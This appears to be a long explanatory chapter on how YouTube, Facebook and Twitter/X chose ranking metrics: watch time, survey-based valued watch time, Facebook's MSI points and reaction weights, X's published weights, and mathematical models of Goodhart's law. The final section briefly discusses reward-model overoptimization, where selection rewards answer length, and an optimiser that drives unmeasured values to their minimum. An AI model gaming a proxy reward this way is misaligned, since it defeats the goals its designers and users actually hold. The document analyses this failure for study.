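On 15 March 2012 YouTube changed the target to watch time, the minutes people spend watching. Views fell by almost 20% in a day. Goodrow argued to Tandon that people value their time, so if they spend more of it on YouTube, they must be getting more value from it. YouTube gave creators a similar explanation in a 2012 post, *Why We Focus on Watch Time*. It had previously promoted videos that attracted clicks, and would now promote those that led people to watch more, both of the next video and of the ones after it.

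Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015) reports that as many people visited the site as before, and that average watch time had reached four minutes by May, up from one minute a year earlier. The increase in watch time shows only that the system met its engineers' new goal. The steady number of visitors is slightly better evidence that viewers had not wanted the lost views. Most videos with misleading titles and thumbnails also began to disappear, according to Tandon, and one creator of such videos called Goodrow to complain that he would have to go back to work.

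Optimizing for clicks had served both YouTube and its viewers poorly. Advertisers gained little from people who left after thirty seconds, and longer viewing gave YouTube more chances to show ads.

YouTube then made growth in watch time its main ambition and set a goal of a billion hours a day. In 2012 people watched over 4 billion hours a month, or about 130 million a day. Business Insider gives a growth rate of 50% a year. At that rate, daily viewing would pass a billion hours in about five years. Almost nine years after Goodrow joined YouTube, Lex Fridman interviewed him and put daily viewing at more than a billion hours (Lex Fridman Podcast's *Cristos Goodrow*).

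### How a click model learns watch time

A ranking model has to predict watch time before anyone has clicked. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams, and Sargin, 2016) describes YouTube's solution, a slight change to a standard click model.

An impression is a single showing of a suggested video to a viewer. A logistic regression estimates the probability *p* that the viewer clicks by modeling the odds, *p* / (1 − *p*). Ordinary training gives every impression a weight of 1. YouTube instead weighted each clicked impression by the minutes watched, *T*, and left unclicked impressions at 1. A six-minute view then counts as much as six clicks, and a half-minute view as half a click.

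*Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression*, a blog post, derives what the model learns from this. Take *N* impressions that look the same to the model, of which *k* led to a click. Training chooses the *p* that maximises

ΣT × ln *p* + (*N* − *k*) × ln(1 − *p*)

where ΣT is the total time watched. At the maximum the slope is zero, so ΣT / *p* = (*N* − *k*) / (1 − *p*), and therefore

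*p* / (1 − *p*) = ΣT / (*N* − *k*)

The average watch time per impression is ΣT / *N*. The odds differ from this only in the denominator, so when clicks are rare they are close to the expected watch time. The system can rank videos by the odds without a separate model of how long people watch.

In an invented example, two videos get 1,000 impressions each:

| | Video A | Video B |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 100 | 40 |
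| Minutes watched per click | 0.5 | 6 |
| Total minutes | 50 | 240 |
| Learned odds | 50 / 900 = 0.056 | 240 / 960 = 0.25 |
| Actual minutes per impression | 0.05 | 0.24 |

A system that maximises clicks ranks A first, because people click on it two and a half times as often as B, while one that maximises watch time ranks B first by a wide margin.

The odds are too high by a factor of 1 / (1 − click rate), so they overstate the true figure by about 11% for A and 4% for B. Because the error grows with the click rate, the method still slightly favours videos that attract clicks. If half of all viewers clicked on a video, the odds would be double the true figure, but at the click rates usual for recommendations the error hardly matters.

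A more important limitation is that *T* covers only the video the viewer clicked on. YouTube promised in its 2012 post to take the rest of the session into account, which this formula alone doesn't do.

### What watch time missed

Long videos have an advantage under this target, because there is more of them to watch. Someone who gives up on an hour-long lecture after five minutes adds more watch time than someone who enjoys a four-minute song to the end. *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* (2022), a paper about a short-video platform, tries to correct for length. Its method sorts videos into groups of similar duration and learns to predict where a view's watch time ranks within its group, for example in the top tenth. This made predictions more accurate and increased viewing on the platform. But the method changed only how watch time was predicted,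 and the platform's target was still more watch time.

YouTube reported in its 2012 post that some creators were already making longer videos in response to the new target. It warned them that this might not work, since viewers leave when a video drags on. Others were making shorter videos so that a larger share of viewers would reach the end, which YouTube also discouraged.

The warning was only partly right, because padding raises a video's watch time unless it drives viewers away fast enough to cancel the gain. Suppose viewers watch all of a six-minute recipe video, and the creator then stretches it to twelve minutes by putting the crucial step near the end. If the same number of people click and they watch for eight minutes on average, the video's watch time rises by a third, although many of them would have preferred the short version.

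Watch time also doesn't distinguish time well spent from time that people later regret. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Goodrow described flicking through TV channels late at night, ending up watching *Under Siege 2*, and wishing the next day that he had gone to bed or read a book. In his 2021 account, he makes the same point about staying up watching random YouTube videos when he could have been learning a language.

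Some people also watched videos that YouTube considers bad for the public. It calls these borderline content because they come close to breaking its rules. One example is a video claiming that the Moon landing was faked. An hour spent on such videos adds as much to watch time as an hour spent on any others.

### Surveys and valued watch time

To measure regret, YouTube began asking viewers, often the next day, to give videos they had watched one to five stars. It counts only the time spent on videos that the viewer gave four or five stars as "valued watch time." YouTube also asks viewers to explain low and high ratings.

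This can reverse a ranking based on watch time. Suppose only 30% of the people who watched video B above would give it four or five stars. A third video, C, gets 50 clicks from 1,000 impressions, each leading to 4 minutes of viewing, and 80% of its viewers would rate it that highly. B has more watch time, 240 minutes to 200. But if viewers watched for equally long whether or not they liked a video, C has more valued watch time, 160 minutes to 72.

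Most people don't answer surveys. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reports that users of a video service other than YouTube clicked on fewer than 2% of its questionnaires. At that rate, if every viewer of B got a questionnaire, 40 views would bring in less than one answer on average.

So YouTube trains a model to predict the answer each person would give about each video. The model learns from the answers people did give and from their other behaviour. YouTube then uses the predicted answer in its ranking, alongside the predicted click and the predicted watch time. To check the model, Google keeps some real answers out of the training data and compares them with the predictions.

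That check is sensible, but it uses answers only from people who respond to surveys, so it can't show whether the model is right about the many who don't. If people who feel they have wasted an evening are less likely to fill in a survey about it, the model will underestimate regret, and the check won't reveal the error.

Other platforms use the same method. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) reports that five of the seven platforms at a workshop already used surveys about individual items. It notes that predicting a survey answer is no different in principle from predicting a like. Several of the platforms had found that the same model worked better for some types of content than for others, which matters if a platform uses predicted ratings to compare, say, a news report with a music video.

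Surveys also affect which changes YouTube launches. Goodrow told the podcast that YouTube runs A/B tests on nearly every change, for between a week and several months, and measures hundreds of variables. A rise in five-star ratings and a fall in the number of videos people dismiss both count as good signs. He said the simplest sign that someone had found value was that they came back another day, a measure close to Bing's sessions per user.

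### Combining the objectives

Once YouTube had several targets, it needed a way to combine them. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao et al., 2019) describes the ranker that chose which videos to suggest beside the one a person was watching. The paper starts from the observation that no single behaviour reliably shows what is useful to a viewer, because people click on things they end up disliking and rate only what they have already chosen.

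The ranker takes a few hundred candidates and predicts how users will engage with each one, using measures such as clicks and time spent watching, and how satisfied they will be, using measures such as likes, ratings and dismissals. It estimates the probability of yes-or-no behaviours, such as a click or a like, and predicts numerical values for time and ratings.

One network makes all these predictions, which saves computing power. But if the features that predict a click are different from those that predict a high rating, training on one task can make the network worse at the other. The engineers therefore divided part of the network into several smaller networks, called experts, and gave each task its own gate, a set of learned weights that determines how much the task draws on each expert. This lets conflicting tasks rely on different experts while similar tasks can still share them.

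The training data is also biased by position, because people often click on a video when the old system has put it at the top of the list. A new model trained on these clicks will overrate the video and put it at the top again. To break this loop, Kumthekar and colleagues added a small side network that takes the video's position as input and estimates how much it contributed to the click. The main network then learns from the remainder.

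The last step combines the predictions into one score by what the paper calls weighted multiplication. X's formula, by contrast, adds up weighted probabilities. One way to weight a product is to raise each prediction to a power:

score = (predicted minutes)^*a* × (predicted satisfaction)^*b*

With *a* and *b* both equal to 1, a video with 6 predicted minutes and a satisfaction of 0.3 scores 1.8, and one with 4 minutes and 0.6 scores 2.4. If *b* is 0.5 instead, the first scores about 3.3 and the second about 3.1, so the order reverses. When the predictions are multiplied, one very low prediction also pulls down the whole score, while if they are added, a high prediction elsewhere can make up for it.

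As at X, people set the weights. The engineers tuned them by hand to get the best results on both engagement and satisfaction. The paper reports substantial improvements in live experiments on YouTube. The measures of success included engagement, so these improvements don't show that viewers were better off by the same amount.

Google has since automated more of this step. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that turns predictions of short-term behaviour into a list of videos intended to maximise long-term satisfaction. YouTube has also used reinforcement learning, which a later section covers.

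### Critics of watch time and of surveys

Bergen and Shaw (2019) report in *YouTube Now Tracks ‘Quality Watch Time’* that critics inside and outside YouTube blamed watch time for favouring outlandish and offensive videos. A YouTube spokeswoman replied that the company had adopted watch time to reduce clickbait and had changed its recommendations in 2016 to focus on satisfaction.

Watch time was a good remedy for misleading thumbnails, but it gave no protection against misleading videos that people watched to the end.

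Google offers several arguments that it never benefited from borderline content. When YouTube demoted racy and tabloid-style videos, watch time rose 0.5% over two and a half months. Videos claiming the Earth is flat get far fewer views on average than videos saying it is round. Many advertisers also refuse to advertise beside borderline content, so YouTube earns less from it.

The first of these is the best evidence, although it concerns tabloid videos, not conspiracy theories. It also suggests that the recommender had been promoting videos that reduced its target metric, perhaps because it predicted viewing well over the next few minutes but badly over the following weeks. The argument about flat-Earth videos is weaker because a recommender predicts what a particular person will watch, and a video that bores most people may still hold a few for hours. There are also many more flat-Earth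 videos than round-Earth ones, as Google points out, so a low average per video can add up to a large total.

In 2019 YouTube began to demote borderline content in its recommendations. In the United States, the time people spent watching such videos through recommendations, on channels they did not subscribe to, fell by 70%. This was a success, as YouTube says, but the size of the fall also implies that its recommendations had been responsible for much of that viewing. YouTube aims to keep views of borderline content that come from recommendations below 0.5% of all views. If the share of viewing time were the same, that would allow up to 5 million hours a day out of a billion.

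Surveys did not satisfy the critics either. Becca Lewis, a Stanford researcher who studied YouTube, told Bergen and Shaw that loyal viewers tend to like their favourite stars' videos and rate them highly, whatever the content. For example, the five most recent videos from Red Ice TV, a channel that critics accuse of promoting white supremacy, had over 30 times as many likes as dislikes. She argued that scoring videos by viewers' reactions relies on the wrong assumption that an extremist video will displease its audience. Viewers can also react badly for reasons unrelated to the video. Huge numbers of them disliked YouTube's own review of 2018 to protest against the company's policies for creators.

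In its 2021 account, Google concedes that someone may be very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat, and says that YouTube will not necessarily recommend them. For news and information, YouTube therefore pays people around the world to judge videos by published guidelines. The criteria include the speaker's expertise and reputation, and whether the content is misleading or could cause harm. YouTube trains a model on these judgements and applies it to every video, promoting those scored as authoritative and demoting those scored as borderline.

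YouTube uses the raters to catch harm to the public that a survey of satisfied viewers would not reveal. It asks them to follow scientific consensus, which is clear on the shape of the Earth but gives less guidance on politics.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how far these additions have displaced watch time. In 2019 Bergen and Shaw found that YouTube had not yet settled how "quality watch time" would work, and the company would not tell them whether it had abandoned the older metric. YouTube had also introduced a measure of total time on the site, including time spent on comments. Google's 2021 account lists clicks, watch time, survey answers, shares, likes and dislikes as signals, and says responsibility can take precedence over all of them. Google gave no weights, explaining that each signal's importance varies by viewer, and YouTube may have changed the mix since then. A later section covers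 internal documents disclosed in court.

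## Facebook's points for interactions between users

After YouTube had moved from clicks to watch time, Facebook announced in January 2018 that it was moving away from time spent, or at least time that people spent watching and reading on their own. According to Lincoln Daily News' *Facebook to emphasize friends, not news*, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg wrote that he was changing his product teams' goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "more meaningful social interactions", which staff shortened to MSI.

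The change applied to the News Feed, the personalised scroll of friends' photos, group posts and news stories where Facebook's users spent most of their time. Zuckerberg wanted less "passive content", which The New York Times' *Facebook Overhauls News Feed to Focus on What Friends and Family Share* (2018) describes as videos and articles that people only watch or read. He cited research suggesting that such use was worse for well-being than interacting with other people. In *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing*, Mosseri (2018), the head of the News Feed, described the aim as more connecting with people and less "consuming media in isolation". Facebook already ranked posts by signals such as reactions, comments and shares. Mosseri explained that it would now also predict which posts a person might want to discuss with friends, and show those higher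 up. Reuters' *Mark Zuckerberg Promises to Make Your Facebook Feed ‘More Meaningful’* (2018) reported that it would show less from publishers and brands, except for their advertisements.

Zuckerberg said he expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook, but thought that the remaining time would be more valuable and that the business would benefit in the long term. *People Spend Less Time on Facebook After News Feed Changes* (Huddleston, 2018) reported on 31 January that the company was already publicising a fall in time spent. Mosseri had planned the new ranking for the following months, so most of that fall probably came from earlier changes.

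*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation, found a second motive in internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had declined throughout 2017, and people had been posting less about their own lives for years. Staff feared that users would eventually leave. They never worked out why the numbers had fallen, but concluded that professionally made video was probably part of the reason.

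A metric that counts comments fits this second motive closely. It fits the first only if the comments do people good.

### Scoring two posts

Staff used a point system to measure whether the change was working. A like earned one point. An emoji reaction, a reshare without text or a reply to an invitation earned five. A significant comment, a message, a reshare with text or an RSVP earned 30. To raise the total, Facebook ordered each person's feed by the interaction it expected from each post. Leaving out many smaller signals, the score is a weighted sum like X's, with an added multiplier for closeness:

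score = Σ (points for action *i* × closeness multiplier × predicted probability of action *i*)

The table compares two invented posts, a friend's photo of her garden and a post demanding a ban on bicycles in the town centre. For each post, it shows how likely one viewer is to take each action and how much that adds to the score, with a closeness multiplier of 1.

| Action | Points | Photo: chance | Photo: score | Bicycle post: chance | Bicycle post: score |
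|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 20% | 0.20 | 3% | 0.03 |
| Emoji reaction | 5 | 6% | 0.30 | 4% | 0.20 |
| Reshare without text | 5 | 0.2% | 0.01 | 1% | 0.05 |
| Significant comment | 30 | 0.5% | 0.15 | 3% | 0.90 |
| Total | | | 0.66 | | 1.18 |

From 100 viewers, the photo gets about 27 actions and the bicycle post gets 11. The bicycle post still scores almost 80% more, because three-quarters of its score comes from comments. The photo would rank first only if a comment were worth less than about nine points. The formula also gives the same 30 points to a kind comment and an insult of equal length.

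The multiplier depended on whether the interaction was between friends, members of a group or strangers. Suppose that an interaction between strangers counts for a third as much as one between friends. If strangers quarrel about bicycles on a public page, the post scores 0.39 and ranks below the photo. If a friend reshares the post and the viewer's friends argue under it, it scores the full 1.18. The multiplier therefore gives more weight to interactions between friends than to those between strangers, whether they are friendly or hostile.

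Facebook also added a term called "downstream MSI" for the comments and shares it expected a post to get along a chain of reshares. If each viewer adds *m* points and brings in *r* further viewers by resharing, the expected total is *m* / (1 − *r*), the same formula as for lifetime value. A small difference in how often people reshare a post can therefore make a large difference in its score. Suppose each reshare reaches 50 people and Facebook counts the later points in full. Then *r* is 0.1 for the photo and 0.5 for the bicycle post. The photo's score rises to 0.73 and the bicycle post's doubles to 2.36, so the bicycle post goes from 1.8 times the photo's score to 3.2 times.

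*Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a Washington Post article based on internal documents, reports that an average post scored a few hundred points, but that a Facebook data scientist discovered in 2019 that scores had no upper limit. A few reached a billion. When Facebook's systems judged a post to be harmful, they could halve its score. This pushed most posts far down the feed, but a post with a billion points stayed at the top even after its score was halved.

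Some weights were also far larger than those in the table. Facebook multiplied the weight of live video by up to 600 to encourage its use, and staff wrote that this had helped several poor-quality videos spread extremely fast. Facebook lowered the maximum multiplier to 60 after the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021.

### What publishers and parties did

Tests in August 2018 showed that the change had worked for the business. People spent less time on Facebook, as the company had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of people using Facebook each day mostly improved. Posts from close connections were also more trustworthy than posts from distant acquaintances, and users found them more meaningful.

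But when data scientists surveyed users repeatedly that summer, many felt that their feeds had become worse. In the autumn Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the most divisive posts were going viral. A BuzzFeed post listing things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. Many of the comments attacked BuzzFeed for writing it or argued about race. Articles on animals and self-care had trouble reaching users. Peretti added that his staff felt pressure to make bad content.

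Peretti had a business reason to complain, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of 2018, but Facebook's own data scientists agreed with him. They concluded that the heavy weight on reshared material was amplifying angry voices, and found that misinformation, toxicity and violence were "inordinately prevalent" among reshares.

Political parties also adapted to the new ranking. In an internal report from April 2019, two Facebook researchers wrote that a Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative, and the team explicitly attributed the change to the ranking. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Facebook heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India, and some European parties said they had shifted their policies to do better on the platform. A later section covers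 models of how creators respond to such incentives.

Others objected for the opposite reason. Brad Parscale, who ran Donald Trump's 2016 digital campaign, thought the talk of a healthy platform was cover for reducing conservative content. He had noticed political videos losing reach in mid-2017, months before Zuckerberg's announcement, so the MSI ranking can't explain everything he saw.

Facebook's integrity team, which tries to limit harmful content, proposed several remedies. One data scientist suggested in April 2019 that the feed should show fewer "deep reshares", which are reshared posts whose original author the viewer hasn't friended or followed. The team later focused on downstream MSI. In early tests, reducing its effect on posts about politics and health lowered the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change in spring 2020.

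The team then asked to extend this to other topics. Anna Stepanov, who led the work, wrote in April 2020 that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". MSI had thus become a guardrail metric that protected engagement from changes meant to help users by repairing the damage MSI had caused. Bing, by contrast, had used guardrails to protect its users from changes that raised revenue.

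In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on how likely people were to comment on or share political content. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of ranking, said that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the disadvantages of engagement metrics outweighed the benefits.

### The angry reaction, from five likes to none

In 2016, Facebook added five emoji reactions to the like button: love, haha, wow, sad and angry. From 2017, it counted each reaction as five likes. Engineers reasoned that choosing an emoji took an extra step and showed a stronger emotional response. They also tended to give new features a high weight so that people would adopt them. In public, Facebook said that reactions counted for "a little more than likes".

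One employee warned early on that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. People could also use the angry reaction to object to a post, even though pressing it would bring more posts of the same kind. Zuckerberg once encouraged a user to object this way.

In 2018 Facebook cut the weight of every reaction to that of four likes. In 2019 its data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on political and health misinformation, toxic posts and poor-quality news. That April, Facebook introduced a way to demote posts that drew a disproportionate number of angry reactions. A proposal in July would have reduced the weight of several reactions to one like or to nothing, and a later version kept love and sad at four because they were safer. Managers rejected the proposal at the last minute. One employee later wrote that "the voice of caution" had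 won, because the company preferred not to judge between emotions. Staff had also argued that anger could be essential to protests against corrupt governments.

The proposal came up again late in 2019, and Facebook again did not change the weights. Further research showed that people consistently disliked getting angry reactions to their own posts, whether from friends or strangers. In 2020 Facebook cut the weight of all reactions to 1.5 likes. That September it set the angry reaction to zero and raised love and sad to two likes. It also stopped counting single-character comments, which had been worth 15 likes each and which people had used to push posts up the feed.

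Facebook cut the points for an angry reaction to zero three years after employees first raised the problem. Company data scientists then found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence. Users' activity did not change, so Facebook apparently lost nothing.

The new weights would not have helped the garden photo catch up with the bicycle post. Suppose all the photo's reactions are love, while three-quarters of the bicycle post's are angry and the rest are love. With love worth two points and angry worth zero, the photo scores 0.48 and the bicycle post 1.00. Both scores are 0.18 lower than before, so the gap is unchanged. Posts that provoke long arguments get most of their points from comments, so the change must have mattered more for posts that drew angry reactions but little discussion.

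Several critics thought the Post had exaggerated the role of anger. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that the headline and opening focused on one emoji when all five had the same weight. Reason (2021) pointed out that people clicked love 11 billion times a week and angry only 429 million times, so love contributed about 25 times as much to the ranking. Both are right about the numbers, which the Post also reported. But a ranking depends on differences between posts, so a rare reaction can still decide which posts reach the top if it is concentrated on a few of them. Facebook's 2019 research found that angry reactions were concentrated on harmful posts.

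### How far the documents establish cause

Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone said a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and cited research showing that some partisan divisions in American society had been growing for decades before social media existed. Backstrom said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that Facebook had an integrity team for this reason. The fall in time spent supports the company's claim that it was prepared to lose some usage, although the number of daily users mostly rose in the same tests.

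The documents are good evidence of what the ranking showed people. Facebook twice changed a weight, first for downstream MSI and later for the angry reaction, and each time its staff then found less harmful or false material in the feed. The staff had no obvious motive to exaggerate, and the results are what one would expect from the formula.

The evidence about publishers and parties is weaker because it consists mostly of what they told Facebook about themselves, and a party may find it easier to blame an algorithm than to admit that it chose to run a nastier campaign. Their accounts are more credible because similar ones came from several countries and because parties had a clear incentive to do what they described. Hagey and Horwitz also cite an analysis by Constella Intelligence, a digital risk firm, which found that insults and threats on public Facebook pages about Spanish politics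 rose by 43% in the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017. That period began before the ranking changed, and the Catalan conflict is itself a likely cause of the rise.

The documents show very little about polarisation, because more angry posts in a feed don't necessarily make people more hostile to each other. The Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (2020) cites a March 2020 survey in which 60% of Americans thought the biggest technology companies were helping to divide the country, while 11% thought they were uniting it. The survey measured only what people believe about the companies. A later section covers experiments that changed people's feeds and measured their attitudes.

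### Twitter's weights and X's

Facebook has long kept its weights secret, saying that publishing them would help people game the system. Twitter released most of its recommendation code in March 2023. According to the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, found the ranking weights in an accompanying file.

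Twitter's weights, like Facebook's points, favored conversation. Allen read the file as making a reply worth 27 reposts, or 75 if the post's author responded to it. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists a reply's weight as only 13.5. Twitter had probably halved the weight in between, since Narayanan's analysis for the Knight First Amendment Institute notes that Twitter updated the file once soon after its release. Unlike Facebook, which gave points for every interaction in its system, Twitter gave large negative weights to predicted objections. Narayanan welcomed this because it lets people improve their feeds by marking what they don't want.

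Musk had promised to keep the 2023 code up to date, but X did not, according to Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code*. An update in May 2026 still left out the numerical weights, according to helloai's *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model*. X published them in August, in a release 10 to 15 times larger than the previous one. Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports that X held back the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules, so that spammers could not learn to evade them. X's Keith Coleman said in an interview quoted by Slashdot that outsiders can run the ranking model themselves.

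| Predicted action | Twitter, 2023 | X, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| "Not interested" and similar | −74 | −43.2 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

The weight of a reply fell from 27 times the weight of a like to 10 times. If people who would press angry on Facebook don't press like, and everyone else who would leave an emoji presses like, the bicycle post scores 0.44 and the photo 0.20 with the 2023 weights. With the August 2026 weights, the bicycle post scores 0.18 and the photo 0.16. The photo would then almost catch up if the bicycle post's chance of getting a "not interested" were 0.05 percentage points higher than the photo's.

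Comparisons between the two years are only approximate, because the models that produce the probabilities have also changed. JOPR also lists a weight of 20 for copying a post's link and 0.004 for each second that someone looks at the post. X multiplied the scores of posts from accounts the viewer does not follow by 0.75, which is a simpler way to favor close connections than Facebook's multipliers.

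Later in 2026, X began to act against replies written for the sake of the score. It labels replies that arrive implausibly fast, and for 30 days it hides them from the "For You" feed and does not notify the original author. Kahawatungu's *X Algorithm Update* reports that large accounts are exempt. Mick, the user who reads each release with the help of an AI model, found another label for posts that fish for replies. X says this label removes the points for predicted replies, but Mick could not confirm from the public code that this was already in force. Facebook had made a similar change when it stopped counting one-character comments.

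Mick also found a feature that X had built but left switched off. It would cut the score of a stranger's post by 70% if the post drew more than seven reposts per 100 likes, a pattern that X calls "negativity". The bicycle post, with 25 reposts per 100 likes, would lose most of its score, and the photo, with fewer than one, would lose nothing. The feature is close to what Facebook's integrity team wanted to do about reshares in 2019. Amnesty International (2025) analysed X's code after the racist riots in Britain in 2024, when false claims that a Muslim immigrant had carried out an attack spread widely on the platform. Code can show which posts a system favours, but measuring how much the ranking contributed to the violence would require data on who saw which posts.

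X has also moved back towards time spent, the target that Facebook gave up in 2018. In October, Musk announced models that better predict reading time and shared a chart of the total seconds people spend on X each day, saying the figure was reaching new highs almost daily, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*. That same month, Facebook began to let people describe in their own words what they want to see more or less of. Meta says in *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026) that recommendations respond within the same session. Facebook combines these requests with what it infers from likes, comments, viewing and thousands of other signals, so someone who asks for fewer arguments but keeps joining them still gives the system conflicting evidence. Meta does not explain in the announcement whether the requests or the inferences count for more.

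## Why maximising a proxy can lower the goal

Views at YouTube and comments at Facebook seemed to be good proxies until the companies began to rank by them. Goodhart's law describes this pattern but doesn't explain it, and several researchers have since tried to do so with mathematical models. The predicted losses range from trivial to unlimited, depending mostly on what the researchers assume about the part of the goal that the metric doesn't measure.

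### Four kinds of failure

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which a metric can fail once someone selects for it.

Regressional failure comes from noise. Suppose a team tests hundreds of changes to a feed, the average change has no effect, and half of the variation in the measured gains is due to chance. The change with the largest measured gain, say 2%, probably owes part of that gain to chance, and its true gain will be about 1% on average. The metric exaggerates the improvement, but choosing that change still helps. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, this seems to be the easiest kind of failure to overcome, because Bayesian statistics can correct for it, which in this example means halving every measured gain.

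Extremal failure occurs when the metric goes beyond the range where it tracked the goal. People who watch a video service for 40 minutes a day may well enjoy it more than people who watch for 20. A system that maximises minutes may end up with people who watch for six hours, and for them another hour may be a sign of insomnia rather than enjoyment. *Embedded Agency* compares this to extrapolating from data. This failure is harder to anticipate than noise because past records contain few cases this extreme.

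Causal failure occurs when the metric and the goal are correlated only because something else affects both. Suppose people with close friends on a social network comment more and are also happier. Comments then predict happiness, but a feed that provokes arguments between strangers will increase comments without creating the friendships that make people happier. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of models that predict human ratings, gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a model may learn to reward length, and selecting answers by its scores then produces long answers that are no better.

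In adversarial failure, other people exploit the metric for their own ends, as YouTube creators did with misleading thumbnails. The next section covers models of how creators compete.

The remedy depends on why maximising the proxy lowers the goal. A larger sample reduces noise, but it takes an experiment to show that comments don't cause happiness. An experiment that ends before creators notice the new target won't show how they will exploit it.

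### When the metric leaves something out

Manheim and Garrabrant's classification explains why a metric fails but not how much is lost. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, calculate the loss for a metric that is accurate but incomplete. In their example, the designer of a recommender cares about four attributes: ad revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). The true value is their sum:

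U = A + B + C + D

Users' attention and the space on the screen are limited, which they represent as

A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100

Because the attributes are squared, each further unit of an attribute uses up more of the 100 than the last. Raising one from 0 to 1 uses up 1, and raising it from 6 to 7 uses up 13. The designer gets the highest total, 20, by setting each attribute to 5.

Community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designer sets the system to maximise only revenue plus engagement quality (A + B). If no attribute can fall below zero, the system ends up with 7.07 of each and zero of the other two attributes, for a total of 14.1.

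The loss comes late. Suppose the feed starts out roughly chronological, with A and B at 2 and C and D at 6, which uses only 80 of the 100. If the system treats A and B alike, and C and D alike, it passes through these points:

| | A and B, each | C and D, each | Metric (A + B) | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| No attention left unused | 3.74 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| Highest true value | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
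| True value back to where it started | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Highest metric | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

True value stays at or above its starting level for most of the increase in the metric, but gaining the last 1% of the metric lowers true value by almost 2 points.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove two general results. The first is that if the system settles, every attribute that the metric omits ends at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the system could lower that attribute and use the freed resources to raise the metric, so it would not yet have settled.

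That minimum may be tolerable, but the second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Then maximising any metric that omits an attribute will eventually push the true value below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds whatever search method the system uses. If the condition fails, a system can push at least one incomplete metric to its limit while the true value keeps returning to some fixed level.

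Diminishing returns, together with some technical conditions, are enough to meet the requirement. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the true value gained per unit of resource spent on it. In the example, sensitivity is 1 / (2 × the attribute's level), which is 0.25 for revenue at level 2 and about 0.08 for well-being at level 6.

Their recommender isn't strictly a case of the second theorem, although they present it as one. The theorem requires that lowering an attribute always frees resources. In the recommender, resource use is a sum of squares, which grows again when an attribute goes below zero. The system therefore gains nothing by making the community actively miserable, and the loss stops at 14.1. The example shows that an incomplete metric can leave the designer worse off than before, but not that the harm is unlimited.

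The paper proposes three remedies. The first is to make the system hold the omitted attributes constant. From the starting point above, it would use the remaining attention, reach 19.5 and stop. This always helps, but the designer must know which attributes affect well-being. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that this is difficult when many attributes are omitted and some are unknown.

In the second remedy, the designer changes the metric at regular intervals. If the system might wreck one attribute for a tiny gain in another, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. The remedy therefore relies on the assumption that the system wastes nothing. Under that assumption, small gains in the metric are also gains in the goal if the designer includes the most sensitive attributes in the metric. In the example, the designer should start with revenue and engagement quality, and stop the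 system when all four attributes reach 5.

The third remedy combines the other two. The metric contains whichever attributes are currently the most and least sensitive, the system holds the rest constant, and the process converges on the best possible outcome. But at the starting point above, this means trading revenue or engagement quality against diversity or well-being, so the designer has to measure the attributes that the original metric left out because they were hard to measure.

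Guardrail metrics are a cruder version of the first remedy, and they work well in this example. If the system must keep diversity at 5 or above, the final total rises from 14.1 to 17.2, although well-being still drops to zero. A minimum of only 3 on each omitted attribute raises the total to 18.8, so loose guardrails on both do better than a strict one on diversity alone.

The designer in this example cares about all four attributes. If a company wanted only ad revenue, its metric would match its goal exactly, and it would raise A to 10 and let the other three go to zero.

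### When the metric contains large errors

A metric can also cover everything that matters and still contain errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write it as

M = G + ξ

where G is the true value of an item and ξ is the error. To optimise is to keep only the items with the highest M. They ask what happens to G as the selection becomes stricter, and find that this depends mainly on how common very large errors are.

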